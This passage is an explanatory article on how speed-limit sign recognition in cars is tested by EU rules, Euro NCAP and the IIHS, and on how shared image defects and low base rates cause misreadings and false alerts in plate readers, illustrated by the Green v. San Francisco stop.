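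In the first test, testers put up at least three different numerical speed limit signs that are not in the car's map, so the car has to detect them itself or receive the information from other vehicles. It must display each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign, which is 72 m at 130 km/h. The second test is a 400 km drive on public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness. The car must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways.

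The rules cover the car's full speed range and both day and night, but they do not require recognition in blinding sunlight or in fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs harder to see. They also require recognition only when the driver has a clear view of the sign for at least one second. On the long drive, testers disregard signs that are tilted, turned or partly hidden, and signs whose meaning or position is ambiguous.

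The manufacturer can ask for those signs to count when the car gets them right. Suppose 40 km of the 400 km depend on such signs, and the car is right for 320 km of the other 360. Its score is 88.9%, which is a fail. If the car also displays the right limit on those 40 km and the testers agree to include them, its score rises to 360 out of 400, the 90% it needs to pass. If the car displays the wrong limit there, the 40 km don't count.

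Euro NCAP awards European cars their safety stars but does not decide whether they may be sold. Until 2025, its road check of speed limit displays covered only 100 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Two of Thatcham's cars had gone through this older assessment. Euro NCAP rated speed assistance "adequate" in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, whose rating also covers the i5.

The new check, in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), covers at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance at night. Extra cameras, radar and LiDAR on the car establish the true limits. The protocol scores distance and events separately, and an event includes any change in either the displayed limit or the real one. A car that displays the speed limit from a sticker on a lorry therefore loses marks even if the real limit hasn't changed. It can also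 gain marks by ignoring a sign that applies only to other vehicles.

The car has to be right for more than 80% of the distance to earn the first half of the accuracy points. The other half is based on events, and its threshold is written as "80 -10%", which probably means 70%. The draft in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024) set it at 80%. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would pass at 70% and fail at 80%, though Thatcham and Euro NCAP count events somewhat differently. Al-Ani thinks the minimum should be 90%, which only the BMW reached.

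The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States is also preparing a test. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) mainly checks whether the car warns a speeding driver, under conditions that make sign recognition easy.

| | EU approval | Euro NCAP from 2026 | IIHS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Test signs, plus 400 km of public roads | At least 2,000 km of public roads | Straight, flat closed track |
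| Light | Day and night, without blinding sun | Day, plus at least 10% at night | Daylight above 2,000 lux; sun at least 15° high if ahead |
| Weather | No fog, heavy rain or snow that affects the visibility of signs | No set conditions | No rain, snow or fog |
| Sign angle | Tilted, turned and partly hidden signs normally excluded | No set angles | Upright signs beside a straight road |
| Speed | Full range of the car | At least 60% motorway driving | Warnings tested at 30 to 64 mph |
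| Pass mark | 90% of distance, 80% on each road type | Over 80% of distance; separate mark for events | Not yet set |

None of the three tests requires a minimum amount of driving in rain, fog or low sun. Euro NCAP's long route will probably include some bad weather, but the amount could differ between cars. A high score in any of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well a car reads signs on a wet evening, when blur, darkness and reflections occur together.

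### What a manual discloses

A Kia manual covers much of what the tests leave out. Its *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the function may fail when rain, snow or fog makes a sign hard to see, or when the sign is partly in shadow, bent or at an angle. Sun glare, reflected light, weak headlamps and sudden changes in brightness, as at the end of a tunnel, may also cause failure. It may also fail if the sign is distant or illuminated, or if the car is shaking heavily or moving too fast to leave time for recognition.

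These warnings cover most of the acquisition effects that a driver could notice. They omit noise, compression and sharpening, which no driver could observe. Kia also discloses errors unrelated to image quality, such as those caused by faulty navigation data, new roads, and signs for an exit or a neighbouring road.

The manual describes when drivers should doubt the display, but it gives no maximum speed or sign tilt for reliable readings and no error rate for rain.

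### Number plates and false alerts

Police forces use cameras to read the number plates of passing cars and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. Published accuracy figures, such as those for the plate reader mentioned earlier, come from test photographs, so a particular roadside camera could be more or less accurate.

Even a low rate can produce many false alerts, because nearly all passing cars are innocent. Let cameras read *N* plates a day and misread a share *m* of them, let a misread number have a chance *q* of being on the list, and let *W* wanted cars pass. Then

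false alerts = N · m · q
correct alerts = W · (1 − m)

Suppose the cameras read 100,000 plates a day and misread 1% of them, which gives 1,000 wrong numbers. A common Californian format has a digit, three letters and three more digits, so it allows 10 × 26³ × 10³, or about 176 million, combinations. If the list of wanted plates contains 176,000 of them and errors are spread evenly, each wrong number has a one in 1,000 chance of matching, which gives about one false alert a day. If five wanted cars also pass each day, about one alert in six is false, although the reader is 99% accurate.

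The tested reader misread 9.6% of especially difficult images. At that rate, it would produce almost ten false alerts a day and between four and five correct ones, so two thirds of the cars that police were told to stop would be the wrong ones.

In March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on Denise Green's number plate as a 7, which produced a number on the wanted list. According to the federal appeals court's 2014 ruling in Green v. City and County of San Francisco, it was dark and the reader's photograph was too blurred to check. A dispatcher confirmed that the number was wanted and that it belonged to a GMC truck. Green was driving a Lexus, but officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her before anyone had compared her plate with the number. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful. This single case does not show how often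 such stops happen.

### When every frame has the same defect

A car or roadside camera usually takes several pictures of the same sign or plate, so the simplest safeguard against misreading is to read each picture and take the most common result. This cannot correct for a defect that appears in every frame, such as the crack in the lens described earlier.

Combining frames corrects random errors but not defects that spoil every frame. Suppose 5% of signs have such a defect, such as a bent plate or low sun behind the sign, and the software misreads 5% of frames of all other signs at random. It then misreads nearly 10% of single frames. A majority vote over five frames cuts the random errors to about 0.1%, but the total error falls only to 5.1%, and a hundred frames would still leave 5%. The errors that recurred on a second pass in Zagreb are of the kind that extra frames don't correct. A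 car that keeps its reading of a sign in memory until it has passed the sign may also keep a misreading.

Confidence thresholds have a related weakness. If one frame favours 80 over 30 by nine to one, a cautious system might wait for more evidence. Software that treats five such frames as independent multiplies their odds:

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049 to one

If the same smear on the windscreen turned the 3 into an 8 in every frame, the five frames together contain hardly more information than the first, so the real odds are still about nine to one. Even the confidence for a single frame can be misleading, as it was in the simulated heavy rain and snow.

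The European rules require the car to alert the driver when it has no reliable speed limit because a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous. Any limit it assumes must be shown with a question mark beside it. The car must also warn of a blocked sensor, unless the cause is temporary, such as sun glare. Neither requirement helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong limit.

Map data is more useful against a shared defect because glare and dirt do not affect it. The European Commission calls the combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital maps the most reliable option, but gives no measured comparison. At roadworks, the temporary limit exists only on the sign, so both sources fail if the sun blinds the camera. When camera and map disagree, the software has to choose between them. The Tesla in Belgium displayed the wrong limit even though it had a correct reading available.

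Maps also go out of date, so manufacturers must offer free updates at least once a year for seven years. Euro NCAP gives extra points for quarterly updates, and more for speed limits the car receives continuously while driving.

Thatcham recommends a simpler check that rejects any speed limit not used in the country. This would have removed the 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph readings. It cannot catch an 80 misread as a 30 in a country that uses both limits.

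The driver is the last safeguard. European rules make drivers responsible for knowing the real limit, and they can often work it out from the look of the road when the display is wrong. But low sun that blinds the camera may also dazzle the driver, and Thatcham warns that frequent errors lead people to switch the system off.

In Green's case, the human check failed because the dispatcher received only the number that the software had produced. The dispatcher's confirmation was accurate for that number but could not show whether the software had misread the plate. Sending the blurred photograph to a second person would not have helped much either, because the photograph lacked the necessary detail. An officer who reads the plate on the car has a new view of it and can catch the error.
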